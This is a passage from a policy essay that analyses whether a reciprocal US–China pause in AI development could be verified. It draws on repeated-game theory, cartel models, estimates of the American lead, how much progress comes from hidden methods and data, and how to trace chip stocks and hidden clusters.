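Better monitoring catches more cheats, but analysts who are quick to suspect cheating will also accuse rivals that have kept their word. Tit-for-tat copes badly with false accusations. Suppose A and B have both slowed down, but A misreads a satellite image and believes that B has raced. A races in the next round while B, having seen A cooperate, stays slow. Then B copies A's racing, and A copies B's restraint. They keep alternating, each getting 5 in one round and 0 in the next, for an average of 2.5. Only another misreading can break the pattern, and it is equally likely to restore mutual restraint or to start a mutual race. A mutual race also lasts until one side misreads the other, which starts the alternation again.

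In the long run two such players spend a quarter of their time in mutual restraint, a quarter in a mutual race and half taking turns racing. They average 2.25 points instead of 3, the same as if each chose by tossing a coin. This average does not depend on how often they make mistakes, as long as they make some and are as likely to miss a defection as to imagine one. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, proved more generally that tit-for-tat's performance deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low levels of noise. Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar, in *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, found that occasional unintended errors reduced people's cooperation with a partner who followed strict tit-for-tat.

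The error rate determines how soon quarrels start. If each side misreads the other once in a hundred periods, the first quarrel comes after about fifty periods, or more than twelve years if they check quarterly. If each misreads the other once in ten, it comes after about five. An AI pause meant to last a year or two could therefore survive a low rate of false alarms, but a decade-long halt that relied on guesses about hidden research probably could not.

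Molander's remedy is to forgive some apparent defections unconditionally. If both players ignore one in three, a quarrel has a one-in-three chance of ending in each round. The players average about 2.98 points when each misreads the other 1 percent of the time, and about 2.84 at 10 percent.

Players with these payoffs can safely forgive at most one third of violations. A developer that cheats once gains 2 points. It loses 3 points in the next round if the rival retaliates, which happens two times in three, so its expected loss is also 2. If the rival forgave 40 percent of the time, the expected loss would be 1.8 and occasional cheating would be profitable. A developer that cheated in every round against a player who forgives one third of the time would average 2.33 points, more than the 1 point it would get against strict tit-for-tat but less than the 3 it would get by cooperating. Its victim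 would average 0.67. Constant cheating therefore remains unprofitable, but forgiveness increases the losses of a player whose rival keeps cheating.

It is less settled how forgiving strategies fare in larger populations. *Evolution of cooperation in a particular case* (2015) describes a computer experiment with a hundred strategies, in which the successful ones gradually displaced the others. Constant defection seemed to be winning at first, but a generous version of tit-for-tat eventually drove out everything else. Júnior, da Silva and Wardil (2014) showed in *Reactive Strategies* that generosity wins such contests only if the number of available strategies is not too large. Otherwise, defection wins. We can't learn much directly about two governments from either result, because they are not a population, but the disagreement is a reason not to treat one-third forgiveness as a law.

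Yi, Baek and Choi (2016), in *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat*, add the practical objection that policymakers dislike rules that depend on chance. No president could publicly justify overlooking a violation because of a die roll. A predictable rule, such as retaliating only after two defections in a row, is easier to defend, but a rival could exploit it by cheating every other round, which would never trigger retaliation. The rival would then average 4 points a round and the tolerant side 1.5.

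A side that knows it has made a mistake can also show contrition, which means accepting the other side's retaliation without answering it. *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) compared contrition with generosity. Generosity worked very well against players who had not adapted to noise, but against those who had, contrition restored cooperation even faster and without the risk of exploitation. The paper also tested a strategy called Pavlov, which changes its move whenever the last one gave a poor result, and found that it was not robust. The rule that Yi and colleagues propose starts from an idea similar to contrition, in that a player that recognizes its own error changes its behavior until cooperation has recovered.

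Both remedies were designed for errors in carrying out a move. They would suit a developer whose engineers had accidentally exceeded an agreed limit, since it could admit the breach and accept a matching one from its rival. A developer that has done nothing wrong has nothing to be contrite about, and it may not understand why its rival has started racing. It could only show its records, which raises the problem of access again.

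### Why secrecy and forgiveness do not mix

A player can safely forgive one defection in three only if it detects every defection. A one-off violation gains the cheat 2 points, but the cheat loses 3 points in the next round if the other side notices and retaliates. If the other side notices with probability q and forgives a share g of the violations it notices, q(1 − g) must be at least two thirds to deter cheating. Strict tit-for-tat, which never forgives (g = 0), therefore needs a 67 percent chance of detection, and a player that forgives a third of violations needs 100 percent. If points in the next round count for only 0.9 as much (d = 0.9), strict tit-for-tat needs 74 percent.

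With longer punishments, less detection is enough to deter cheating. Suppose both sides race for a fixed time after each discovered violation and then start again. With d = 0.9, deterrence requires a q of 32 percent if punishments last four periods, 17 percent if they last ten, and the original 11 percent if they are permanent. So a developer can respond mildly to what it sees well, such as a rival's new data center, but it needs severe punishments to deter hidden work on algorithms or secret use of internal models. Severe punishments also do the most damage after a false alarm, and false alarms are most likely where evidence is thin.

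Suppose punishment is permanent and both sides act on the same monitoring report, which shows a real violation with probability q and gives a false alarm with probability f when nobody has cheated. Restraint then holds only if q ≥ 11% + 2f. A false-alarm rate of 5 percent raises the required chance of detection to 21 percent, because a player that expects the agreement to collapse anyway has less to lose by cheating. With that many false alarms, even an agreement that nobody breaks will last only about twenty periods on average.

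Economists have studied this problem in cartels, groups of firms that agree to limit production to keep prices high. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models firms that can see only the market price, not one another's output. A low price might mean that a firm has cheated by overproducing, or that customers bought less. The firms restrict output until the price falls below an agreed trigger, then compete in a price war for a fixed time before restricting output again. This works only if the added risk of setting off a price war exactly balances the profit a firm would make by producing slightly more.

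In the model, no firm ever cheats, yet price wars keep breaking out. The firms take part even though they know that weak demand caused the low price, because if they ignored false alarms, overproducing would become profitable and cooperation would end. Green and Porter give an example in which the price falls below the trigger in 2.5 percent of normal weeks and each price war lasts ten weeks, so a price war starts about once a year. They drew the numbers from estimates for American rail freight in the 1880s.

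With Axelrod's points, the same pattern gives each player 3 for four fifths of the time and 1 for the rest, an average of 2.6. At d = 0.9 it deters cheating if the chance of detection is at least 22 percent. The average is higher than two jumpy tit-for-tat players get in the long run, and the pattern needs far less detection than tit-for-tat does. For AI, both governments would have to accept a temporary return to racing, perhaps after a misleading report, as part of a working agreement. Politicians would find it hard not to present each episode as proof that the other side could not be trusted.

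Green and Porter list what an industry must be like for their model to apply, and an AI race meets the conditions poorly:

- The industry must be stable over time. In an AI race each model may change what the next one is worth. Patell and Guest describe this as a power-shift problem: a penalty that looks heavy today might look trivial to a country that AI had made much richer and stronger. They add that leaders and their intentions change, so a promise that was sincere when one government made it may not bind the next.
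- Firms must compete through output alone. AI developers also compete through data, algorithms and internal use.
- Everyone must see the same signal. A market has one price, but the United States and China have separate satellites and spies, and could honestly disagree about whether a breach had occurred. A joint monitoring body, such as the secretariat sketched in War on the Rocks, would give them a common signal, even an imperfect one.
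- The signal must be an imperfect guide to what firms do, or there would be no price wars to explain. An AI race easily meets this condition.

Governments have one advantage over the cartel, whose members cannot punish a suspected cheat without starting a price war that hurts all of them. The United States could restrict chip exports to China, and China has trade measures of its own, so either could respond to a minor violation without going back to full speed on AI.

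### How far ahead the United States is

How much hidden Chinese progress the United States could absorb depends on the size of its lead.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average, based on release dates. The newsletter ChinaTalk adds about two months to that estimate because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

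Most other estimates are similar. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the best Chinese models six and a half months behind across dozens of tests. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* gives a range of three to six months. In June 2026 David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, put the lead at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). The same article cites Stanford's AI Index, which suggested that Chinese models had largely erased the American advantage in quality. If Stanford is right, the United States has hardly any lead to give up.

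More recent evidence points the other way. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* cites an Epoch comparison that put the Chinese model GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. It reports that the gap could widen to nine months as Washington tightens its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies abroad and American developers make their models harder to copy.

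All of these figures measure the time since the leader was where the follower is now. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes this from the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present position. A pause puts this second lead at risk, and estimating it requires a forecast that depends on the follower's chips, talent and access to the leader's work. The two are equal only if the follower covers the remaining ground as fast as the leader did.

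### How much Chinese developers gain by following

The best-known attempt to work this out comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, as reported by ChinaTalk. The leading American companies have about sixteen times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. That alone should put the Americans about 13 months ahead, judging by how capabilities have risen with compute in the past. The IFP estimates that distillation lets the Chinese companies make up about 6.5 of those months. ChinaTalk's author adds an allowance for the other ways of following the leaders and concludes that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without distillation or those other methods.

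Sixteen is four doublings, so the estimate implies that each doubling of compute adds a little over three months to the lead. On that assumption, American companies that gave up half their compute would lose about three months of their lead. They would gain time if China lost compute. Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* reports that, according to the IFP, remote access to chips abroad provides nearly a quarter of China's compute and smuggled chips a further fifth. If the sixteenfold figure includes both and China lost them, the American advantage would rise to about twenty-nine times, adding nearly three months to the lead. This is a rough rule, since the next doubling may not add as much time as the last.

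The distillation figure is the weaker half of the estimate. The IFP calibrated it on experiments such as those of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, evidence that ChinaTalk describes as useful but scarce. In one experiment, a small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent after training on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's most powerful model. This gain in a small model does not show how many months distillation saves a frontier developer. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, quoted in the Hindustan Times, also thinks the gap could almost double without distillation.

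Following rivals may have limits. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that learning from others probably cannot make up for a tenfold difference in compute. Even a company that understood a rival's innovations on the day of release would need perhaps three months for a new training run, while the rival moved further ahead. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, has banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a Chinese news outlet's paraphrase of his reasoning, which was that copying Claude would at best let ByteDance keep closing the gap and would make it difficult to overtake.

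The amount of copying may also be falling. Anthropic found that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. It says early evidence suggests that its new defenses have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the defenses hold, the Chinese lag should grow toward the 13 or 14 months that ChinaTalk estimates, and the United States will have more room for error.

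### What a six-month pause would cost

Suppose the United States has a seven-month lead and stops all work on better models for six months. The lead stays at seven months if China does the same and falls to one if China continues at full speed. The case that matters most for reciprocity is in between, where China stops everything outsiders can see and secretly continues the rest. If this hidden work supplies 40 percent of normal progress, China gains 2.4 months and the United States is still 4.6 months ahead.

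These calculations assume that a follower's speed does not depend on the leader's, which the evidence on copying contradicts. In the IFP's figures, copying closes half of the gap that compute alone would produce. If it always closed half, a Chinese developer that worked at full speed through the pause would cut its lag without copying from about 14 months to 8, and copying would halve the remaining lag to 4. The pause would then have shortened the US lead from about seven months to four, a loss of three months instead of six.

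| During the six-month pause | Lead left if copying plays no part | Lead left if copying always closes half the gap |
|---|---|---|
| China also stops | 7 months | 7 months |
| China continues hidden work only, at 40% speed | 4.6 months | 5.8 months |
| China continues at full speed | 1 month | 4 months |
| Both continue hidden work at 40% speed | 7 months | 7 months |

The right-hand column may be too generous to the United States, since a pause would also give Chinese developers longer to study existing models, and they might close more than half the gap. If the true lead is only three months, a rival at full speed in the middle column would end up three months ahead.

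If both sides secretly continue and their hidden work is equally productive, neither gains on the other, and each advances 2.4 months instead of 6. The pause still slows progress by more than half. American companies might gain a little on Chinese developers, because they have more chips for experiments and the Chinese developers could not copy unreleased models. The danger is that neither side would know that the other's cheating was no greater than its own.

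A lead also gives a government more time to detect cheating. A rival working secretly at 40 percent speed would need seventeen and a half months to erase a seven-month American lead. If the American government had a 12 percent chance of detecting the work in any month, it would have a 90 percent chance of finding it before then. Against a rival at full speed, it would have seven months and would need a 28 percent monthly chance for the same 90 percent chance overall, although work on that scale should also be easier to detect. With a three-month lead, the required monthly chance rises to 26 percent against the slower rival and 54 percent against the faster one.

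China would have no lead to protect it from undetected cheating. If it paused for six months while American companies secretly continued at 40 percent speed, it would be 9.4 months behind instead of 7, and would not have the new American models it normally copies. A Chinese government that feared an American breakout would therefore have reason to demand more inspection than the United States needs, because equal monitoring rights would leave China with the bigger risk. The United States can more safely move first, as Osgood recommended, and keep its restraint in place for some months while it waits for China to respond.

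## How much of AI progress comes from inputs that cannot be seen

The calculations in the last section assumed that a rival could stop all its visible work and still advance in secret at 40 percent of its normal speed. That figure comes from comparing how fast the compute in the largest training runs grows with how fast better methods increase what each unit of compute can achieve. Outsiders can estimate the growth in compute reasonably well. Estimates of the improvement from better methods range from none to fifty-fold a year, and researchers disagree about whether methods would keep improving at the old rate if compute stopped growing.

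### The arithmetic of the hidden share

A developer that doubles the efficiency of its methods gains as much effective compute as one that doubles its chips. Ho, Denain and colleagues found in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that capability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, so each doubling adds about the same amount of capability. This makes it possible to count the doublings from chips and from methods and add them together.

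Suppose that the compute in the largest runs grows 5x a year, which is 2.32 doublings, and that methods improve 3x a year, which is 1.58 doublings. Effective compute then doubles 3.91 times a year, and methods supply 41 percent of the doublings. With c for the yearly growth in compute and a for the yearly gain from methods, the formula is:

hidden share = log a / (log a + log c)

If methods improve 6x a year, they account for 53 percent of AI progress. Across Ho and colleagues' full range, from 1x (no improvement) to 50x, the share runs from zero to 71 percent.

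If compute froze and methods kept improving as before, AI would advance at a fraction of its previous speed equal to the hidden share. A seven-month lead would last 17.5 months against a rival advancing at 40 percent speed, about 13 months at 53 percent, and about 10 months at 71 percent.

The formula treats all physical compute as visible, which overstates what rivals can see. A company could double its largest training run by using chips that had been serving customers, and satellite photographs would not show the change.

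### What the estimates measure

The figure of 3x a year comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They compared how well 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted the next word in standard collections of text. They then fitted a formula in which a model makes fewer errors as it gets bigger or sees more text, and better methods make each unit of size and text more effective every year. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months, with an uncertainty range of five to fourteen months.

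At that rate, better methods between 2014 and 2023 had the same effect as a 22,000-fold increase in compute. Physical compute grew about a millionfold over the same years, so methods supplied about 42 percent of the combined doublings. The paper also averaged each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added, and found that algorithms accounted for only 5 to 40 percent of the gains. Both results cover pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, but not what developers do to the model afterwards. They also cannot separate better algorithms from better data.

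The 6x figure comes from the *Rosetta Stone* paper, which uses benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models. Most benchmarks become too easy within a year or two, so Ho and colleagues placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. They estimated the effect of compute alone from three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, each of which includes several sizes built with the same recipe, and credited the rest of the improvement at the frontier to methods. The first two generations imply that methods improve 4x to 5x a year, and the third implies 20x. They were suspicious of the third but had no strong reason to exclude it, which is largely why their range is so wide.

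Their scale allows a check that does not depend on a figure for compute growth. Frontier models gained about 0.55 points a year, and they estimate that methods would have added about 0.3 points, or 54 percent of that gain, with compute held fixed. Their range of 0.1 to 0.5 points corresponds to 18 to 91 percent, so the uncertainty is just as large with this method.

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, a first author of both papers, has since given his best guess for all stages of training. He thinks methods improve about 10x a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2x and 50x. The hidden share would then be 59 percent, or somewhere between 30 and 71 percent. His simplest evidence is a comparison of two OpenAI models, GPT-3 and the much later gpt-oss-20b. They used about the same training compute, but gpt-oss-20b does far better on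 a test of general knowledge, which implies a gain of 2x to 5x a year.

He acknowledges that the evidence is weak. Companies rarely publish their training compute, and they sometimes train models to do well on the tests, which exaggerates progress. His 2024 paper also assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given date. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could distort the result in either direction, and that the true rate might be up to nine times slower.

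Agreement between estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because the estimates don't all measure the same thing. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post, points out that two of three well-known figures of 3x to 4x a year concern the cost of training a model, while the third concerns the cost of running a finished one.

The growth rate of training compute can also change quickly. Ho observes that capabilities improved during the year before he wrote without much growth in training compute. If compute only doubled in a year while methods improved 6x, methods would supply 72 percent of the doublings in effective compute, and a rival counting chips would miss most of that year's progress.

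### Gains that need large runs

If better methods made training 10 times more efficient each year, it would be a million times more efficient after six years. Ho finds this hard to reconcile with the designs of OpenAI's GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years apart but do not look different enough to explain a millionfold gain. One possible explanation is that some improvements help little in small training runs but a great deal in large ones.

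Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by replacing the modern components of a small transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, with older ones, one at a time. Most components saved less than half the compute. All the changes they tested, including the switch to the transformer, together cut compute by less than 10x in small runs, far short of 22,000x.

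Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs, the older type of network that transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. When they extended the trend to the training budgets of 2023, the transformer's advantage was several hundredfold. A better rule for dividing a budget between a bigger model and more text produced a second gain that also grows with scale. These two changes account for 88 percent of the gains the researchers could reconstruct, measured in logarithms.

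Part of what Ho's 2024 paper counted as progress in methods would therefore have come from growing compute. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM kept growing after 2017 because developers kept training bigger models. A freeze on compute would stop that growth, and hidden work would have to rely on new discoveries. Discoveries since 2017 have mostly been small. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, in very small runs, all the methods of the decade may have improved efficiency only about 20-fold, which is slower than chips improved.

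The paper's weak point is extrapolation. As Ho notes, its experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ FLOP, but it draws conclusions about runs up to 100,000 times larger. It tested little beyond network design and covered advances only up to 2023, before developers trained models to reason at length. It also suggests that progress comes in rare jumps separated by years of small refinements. If so, a government that assumed a steady average rate of hidden progress would overestimate it in most years and badly underestimate it in a year that brought an advance as large as the transformer.

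*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) attributes an even larger share to compute, 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier. It compares 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025 on a difficult multiple-choice exam and separates the effects of training compute, release date and developer. If that share were the right figure for a freeze, hidden work could sustain only 10 to 20 percent of normal progress.

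The paper's estimate of the hidden share is probably too low for that purpose. Its comparison over time runs from Meta's Llama 2 70B to OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which used about 5,000 times as much training compute. At 5x a year, compute would have grown only about 13-fold in those nineteen months. Llama 2 is a low starting point because OpenAI had released the stronger GPT-4 months earlier, and the compute figure for GPT-4.5 is an outsider's estimate. Compute still dominated when the paper repeated the analysis without such estimates. The paper's rate of improvement for methods that all developers share is much closer to other estimates, at 7.5x over about the same period, or roughly 3.5x a year. Combining that rate with compute growth of 5x a year gives a hidden share of 44 percent.

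The table compares the estimates, assuming compute grows 5x a year, and shows what would happen if a freeze on compute also halved the yearly doublings from methods.

| Source | Yearly gain from methods | Speed left after a freeze | Speed left if the freeze also halves hidden progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1x | 32% | 16% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3x | 41% | 20% |
| Mertens and colleagues, shared methods only | 3.5x | 44% | 22% |
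| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6x | 53% | 26% |
| Epoch AI, Anson Ho's guess | 10x | 59% | 29% |

Whether a freeze slows hidden work matters about as much as which estimate of hidden progress is right. If a freeze halved the pace of hidden work, a rival whose methods normally improve 10x a year would continue at 29 percent of its normal overall pace. A rival whose methods improve 2.1x a year would continue at 32 percent if the freeze did not slow its hidden work.

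### Whether a freeze on compute slows hidden work

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates the computing power behind the paper that introduced each one. About half needed no more than eight H100 chips. About half would also have been possible under a cap on total computation equal to what OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. Nine needed almost no computation because they do the same mathematics faster, though testing them can require many chips at once.

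The transformer was one of the innovations that took little compute to develop. Its inventors used eight chips that together had less than a tenth of the capacity of one H100. A single H100 at full speed could repeat every training run in their paper in about 11 hours. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer accounts for most of the decade's gains, yet its development would have fallen below any compute cap anyone has proposed.

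Barnett's method has limits, most of which he lists himself. He counts an innovation that saves 5 percent of compute the same as one that saves 90 percent, so half of the innovations may not account for half of the gains. He includes only the experiments that researchers published, and they usually publish the ones that worked. He also leaves out the later and larger runs that showed whether an idea still worked at scale, and everything that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not publish. On the other hand, researchers who were short of chips would have wasted less compute.

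The computing power used to develop new innovations has also been growing by a little over 2x a year. If that continues, the typical innovation of 2028 will use about 1,000 H100s, and Barnett thinks that caps at that level might slow progress. But researchers may have used bigger clusters simply because they had them, in which case the trend is weak evidence of how much computing power they need.

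Small experiments have misled the whole field in at least one clear case. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI published a rule for dividing a training budget between the size of the model and the amount of text. The rule called for too little text, partly because their models were small. Researchers at DeepMind corrected it in 2022, and Ho's 2024 paper estimates that the correction cuts the compute needed for a frontier model by a factor of 2 to 4. The benefits of some ideas cannot be seen on a small model. Ho thinks training GPT-2 to reason at length, for example, would probably have been a waste of time.

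However, if companies stop adding chips, their researchers keep all the ones they have. If they also stop large training runs, the chips used for those runs become available for experiments. Fithian's estimate for GPT-6 Astra was more than 100,000 chips, enough to run a hundred of Barnett's typical 2028 experiments at once. A pause limited to large runs might therefore speed up the hidden work for the first few months. It would start to slow that work only when researchers ran out of ideas they could test at the sizes still allowed. Nobody has measured how long this would take. The transformer's history suggests that a small team can make a great discovery, though the corrected 2020 rule suggests that the team may not recognize its importance.

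### Whether more researchers can replace missing chips

Economists put the same question in terms of substitution. If researchers and chips are substitutes, a company short of chips can make up for them by hiring. If they are complements, extra researchers achieve little without extra chips to test their ideas. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to measure which is the case at the leading AI companies. In its basic model, researchers and chips are strong substitutes, but when the model allows for the growing size of frontier experiments, they become almost perfect complements. The data on research compute and wages were thin, so the result depended on the choice of model.

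DeepSeek is a real case of a developer with fewer chips. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) points out that DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million hours of chip time to train, while Meta's similar or slightly weaker Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million hours on better chips. The paper concludes that methods could go on improving even if compute stopped growing. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figures, which cover the training run but not the research that came before it. DeepSeek also drew on American and other foreign research, which kept growing along with American compute. Its chief executive said that the ban on shipments of advanced chips was the company's main problem.

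Automated research makes the answer more important because AI researchers run on chips, so the chip supply would limit the number of researchers as well as the number of experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement (2026)* lists the inputs that could hold back such research: human labor, chips for experiments, chips to run the AI researchers, chips for training, and data. A freeze would restrict the three chip inputs. But better methods let the same chips run more AI researchers, who might then find still better methods.

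That loop speeds up if efficiency more than doubles each time total research effort doubles, and slows down if it less than doubles. If the loop speeds up, a rival could in principle pull far ahead on the chips it already had. Published estimates fall on both sides of that threshold. Ho thinks most of them used too low a figure for past progress, which makes a runaway look less likely than it should. But they also treated gains from bigger training runs as researchers' discoveries, which makes it look more likely. He leans toward the view that limited chips would slow progress a lot, but still gives about a 15 percent chance to methods becoming 100,000 times more efficient within a year.

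*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the newest theoretical paper, models research in which AI systems gradually take over tasks that only people could do. It allows for researchers duplicating one another's work, so that doubling their number less than doubles the rate of progress. But it leaves out shortages of chips for experiments and training, as the paper acknowledges, so it cannot show when such shortages would stop runaway progress.

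Better evidence probably exists inside the companies. Fist, Khan and colleagues say in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that outsiders poorly understand how much of the recent gains came from data, algorithms, bigger models or more practice. An economist with access to one company's records could compare the progress of teams with many chips to that of teams with few. Until someone publishes such a comparison, a government deciding whether to pause should assume that a freeze would barely slow hidden work for the first few months, and would slow it more in each later year. It should also allow for a small chance that automated research breaks this pattern.

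### Data and training environments

Most estimates of progress in methods include better data, which may account for most of it. Patel and Han (2026) tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of text, then trained models with combinations of the two. Newer data made training 12 times more efficient over the period, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. Gundlach and colleagues had judged from other research that most older collections of web text differ by no more than a factor of three.

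With both improvements together, Patel and Han measured a gain of only 1.57x a year, which at face value would make the hidden share 22 percent. They think this measurement understates the gains at the frontier, because their largest run was 10¹⁹ FLOP, about a millionth of what a large commercial run takes. Careful selection of text may also matter less for large models, which have room to absorb poor material. Many recipe improvements keep very large runs from breaking down rather than saving compute, and a small test cannot show that benefit.

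Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), which Ho summarizes, bases a similar conclusion on developers' move from training on raw web pages to training on text that they filter heavily or generate with other models. Millidge also sees signs that algorithms have recently started to contribute more, for example through new ways of training models by trial and error.

Distillation trains one model to copy another. Analysts usually count only the compute used to train the copy, so the result looks like a huge gain in efficiency. Ho cites DistilBERT, an early example, which kept 97 percent of the original model's ability with about 3 percent of the compute. Some of the progress that analysts attribute to methods therefore comes from compute used earlier on another model. Observers could in principle see that compute, which would make the share of progress that comes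 from hidden inputs smaller.

Since 2024 developers have also relied on training environments, which are simulated tasks such as fixing a program or using a website. Software scores the model's attempts, and the model learns from the scores. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. For eighteen months its flagship models improved only through the training done after pretraining and the compute it used. A rival watching for a new giant pretraining run would have concluded that OpenAI was making no progress.

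The studies above hardly measure this stage. Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models because they could not count the compute these models use while answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the first reasoning models improved performance as much as a 10x increase in pretraining compute would have, though they cost more to run. Gains like these came quickly, from work that leaves little trace.

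Rivals can see some of the spending on data. Ho reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including environments, and that Surge AI, which supplies training data, has had revenue of more than $1 billion. A rival could track suppliers' sales or buy from the same suppliers. This would show that a developer was still working on its models during a pause, but not how much the models were improving. If the developer moved this spending in-house, rivals could not see it at all.

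A freeze on chips would not stop people from writing exercises or building environments, so data could become the main route for hidden progress, though it may have its own limits. Patel and Han note that most of the text collections they tested select from the same stock of web pages, and that developers can improve a fixed stock only so far. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers a harder limit, the need to record millions of examples of people doing every kind of job, but argues that data shortages would slow an AI-driven acceleration without preventing it. Patel and Han also report Ryan Greenblatt's point that AI systems could do well at routine experiments such as testing whether a new dataset helps.

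### How long methods stay secret

A rival's hidden progress matters to reciprocity only to the extent that it stays secret. If Chinese engineers find a better training method during a pause and American engineers learn of it six months later, the Americans can use it too once the pause ends. If hidden work moves at 41 percent of normal speed and every discovery takes six months to leak, the cheating side's advantage from methods stops growing at about two and a half months of normal progress, however long the pause lasts. If hidden work moves at 53 percent and discoveries take a year to leak, the advantage stops growing at a little over six months, which is nearly the whole American lead.

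Methods have traditionally spread fast because researchers published them. OpenAI described the design and training data of GPT-3 in detail in 2020, and Google published its scaling laws in 2022. DeepSeek had invented only five of the 17 innovations that Barnett traced in DeepSeek-V3, and that share is probably inflated because companies tend to cite their own work. The leading companies now publish very little about how they train their models.

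The results still suggest that nobody keeps a large secret for long. Ho and colleagues compared the ten best models in late 2025, which came from several companies, and found them within about 0.2 points of one another, or roughly four months of progress at the usual pace. Ho thinks that rapid progress in methods also makes it less surprising that DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's o1 within months, especially if it learned from the outputs of OpenAI's models. Fist and colleagues argue that most or all frontier companies in the United States and China probably already understand the general technical facts about how models improve. They make an exception for specific recent breakthroughs, which one side would most want to hide.

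The main evidence on the other side comes from Mertens and colleagues, who found lasting differences between developers after allowing for compute and release date. Microsoft's models used compute about 60 times more efficiently than those of small developers, while DeepSeek's were only 2.3 times more efficient. The researchers infer that methods spread more slowly than people often assume. But the largest differences are among small models, and some of those differences may reflect training data that bigger models generated. Within the same company, the more efficient models also used compute 41 times as efficiently as the less efficient ones. A rival that tested one released model would therefore learn little about its maker's best methods.

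A pause would probably slow the leaking of methods, because rivals would have fewer new models to test and copy. The estimates of how quickly rivals catch up all come from years of open competition, when companies were releasing new models every few months. A government that relied on those estimates during a long pause would be assuming that methods still leaked as fast as before.

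## How much computing power could be hidden

Scher's plan is to catch secret research when a team moves it to a large cluster. This works only if inspectors know where the large clusters are, so they have to search for any that a rival has not declared.

The search can use sales records, building permits, satellite photographs and electricity data. It would probably find a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents, might miss a cluster of 10,000, and would probably miss a cluster of 1,000. Ten thousand H100s could train a model on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model in 2023, in about two months.

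How much a government can learn also depends on its access. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* divides ten methods into those that need little or no access to the suspected country, those that need its approval, and those that need special rules for hardware. Satellite monitoring and tracking chip sales belong to the first group. Checking electricity records usually belongs to the second, as does checking building permits in countries that do not publish them.

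### Chip sales

Chip makers report their revenue, so analysts can estimate how many AI chips exist. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* combines those reports with analysts' estimates and news of large purchases to estimate who bought the chips.

Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory use these estimates in *How to Catch a GPU*. Epoch had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier chips to a named company (the unit is apparently H100-equivalents, since the total matches Epoch's total in that unit). Chinese companies, which Epoch counted as one group, had another 1.12 million, and a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners had the other 3.36 million. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of this remainder too, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. That gives a rough ceiling on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

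The upper limit on hidden computing power is high. For scale, Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest data center by compute in Epoch AI's catalog, has 1.1 million H100-equivalents. The limit is also uncertain, because a single data error can be as large as the whole unexplained stock. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, an inconsistency in the data had inflated the holdings of unidentified owners, and the world total, by about 1 million H100-equivalents until Epoch corrected it in April 2026.

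Sales records can in principle cover even small numbers of chips, but they show who bought a chip, not where it is or who is using it. Chip makers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers for someone else. Installation can take months more.

### Smuggled chips

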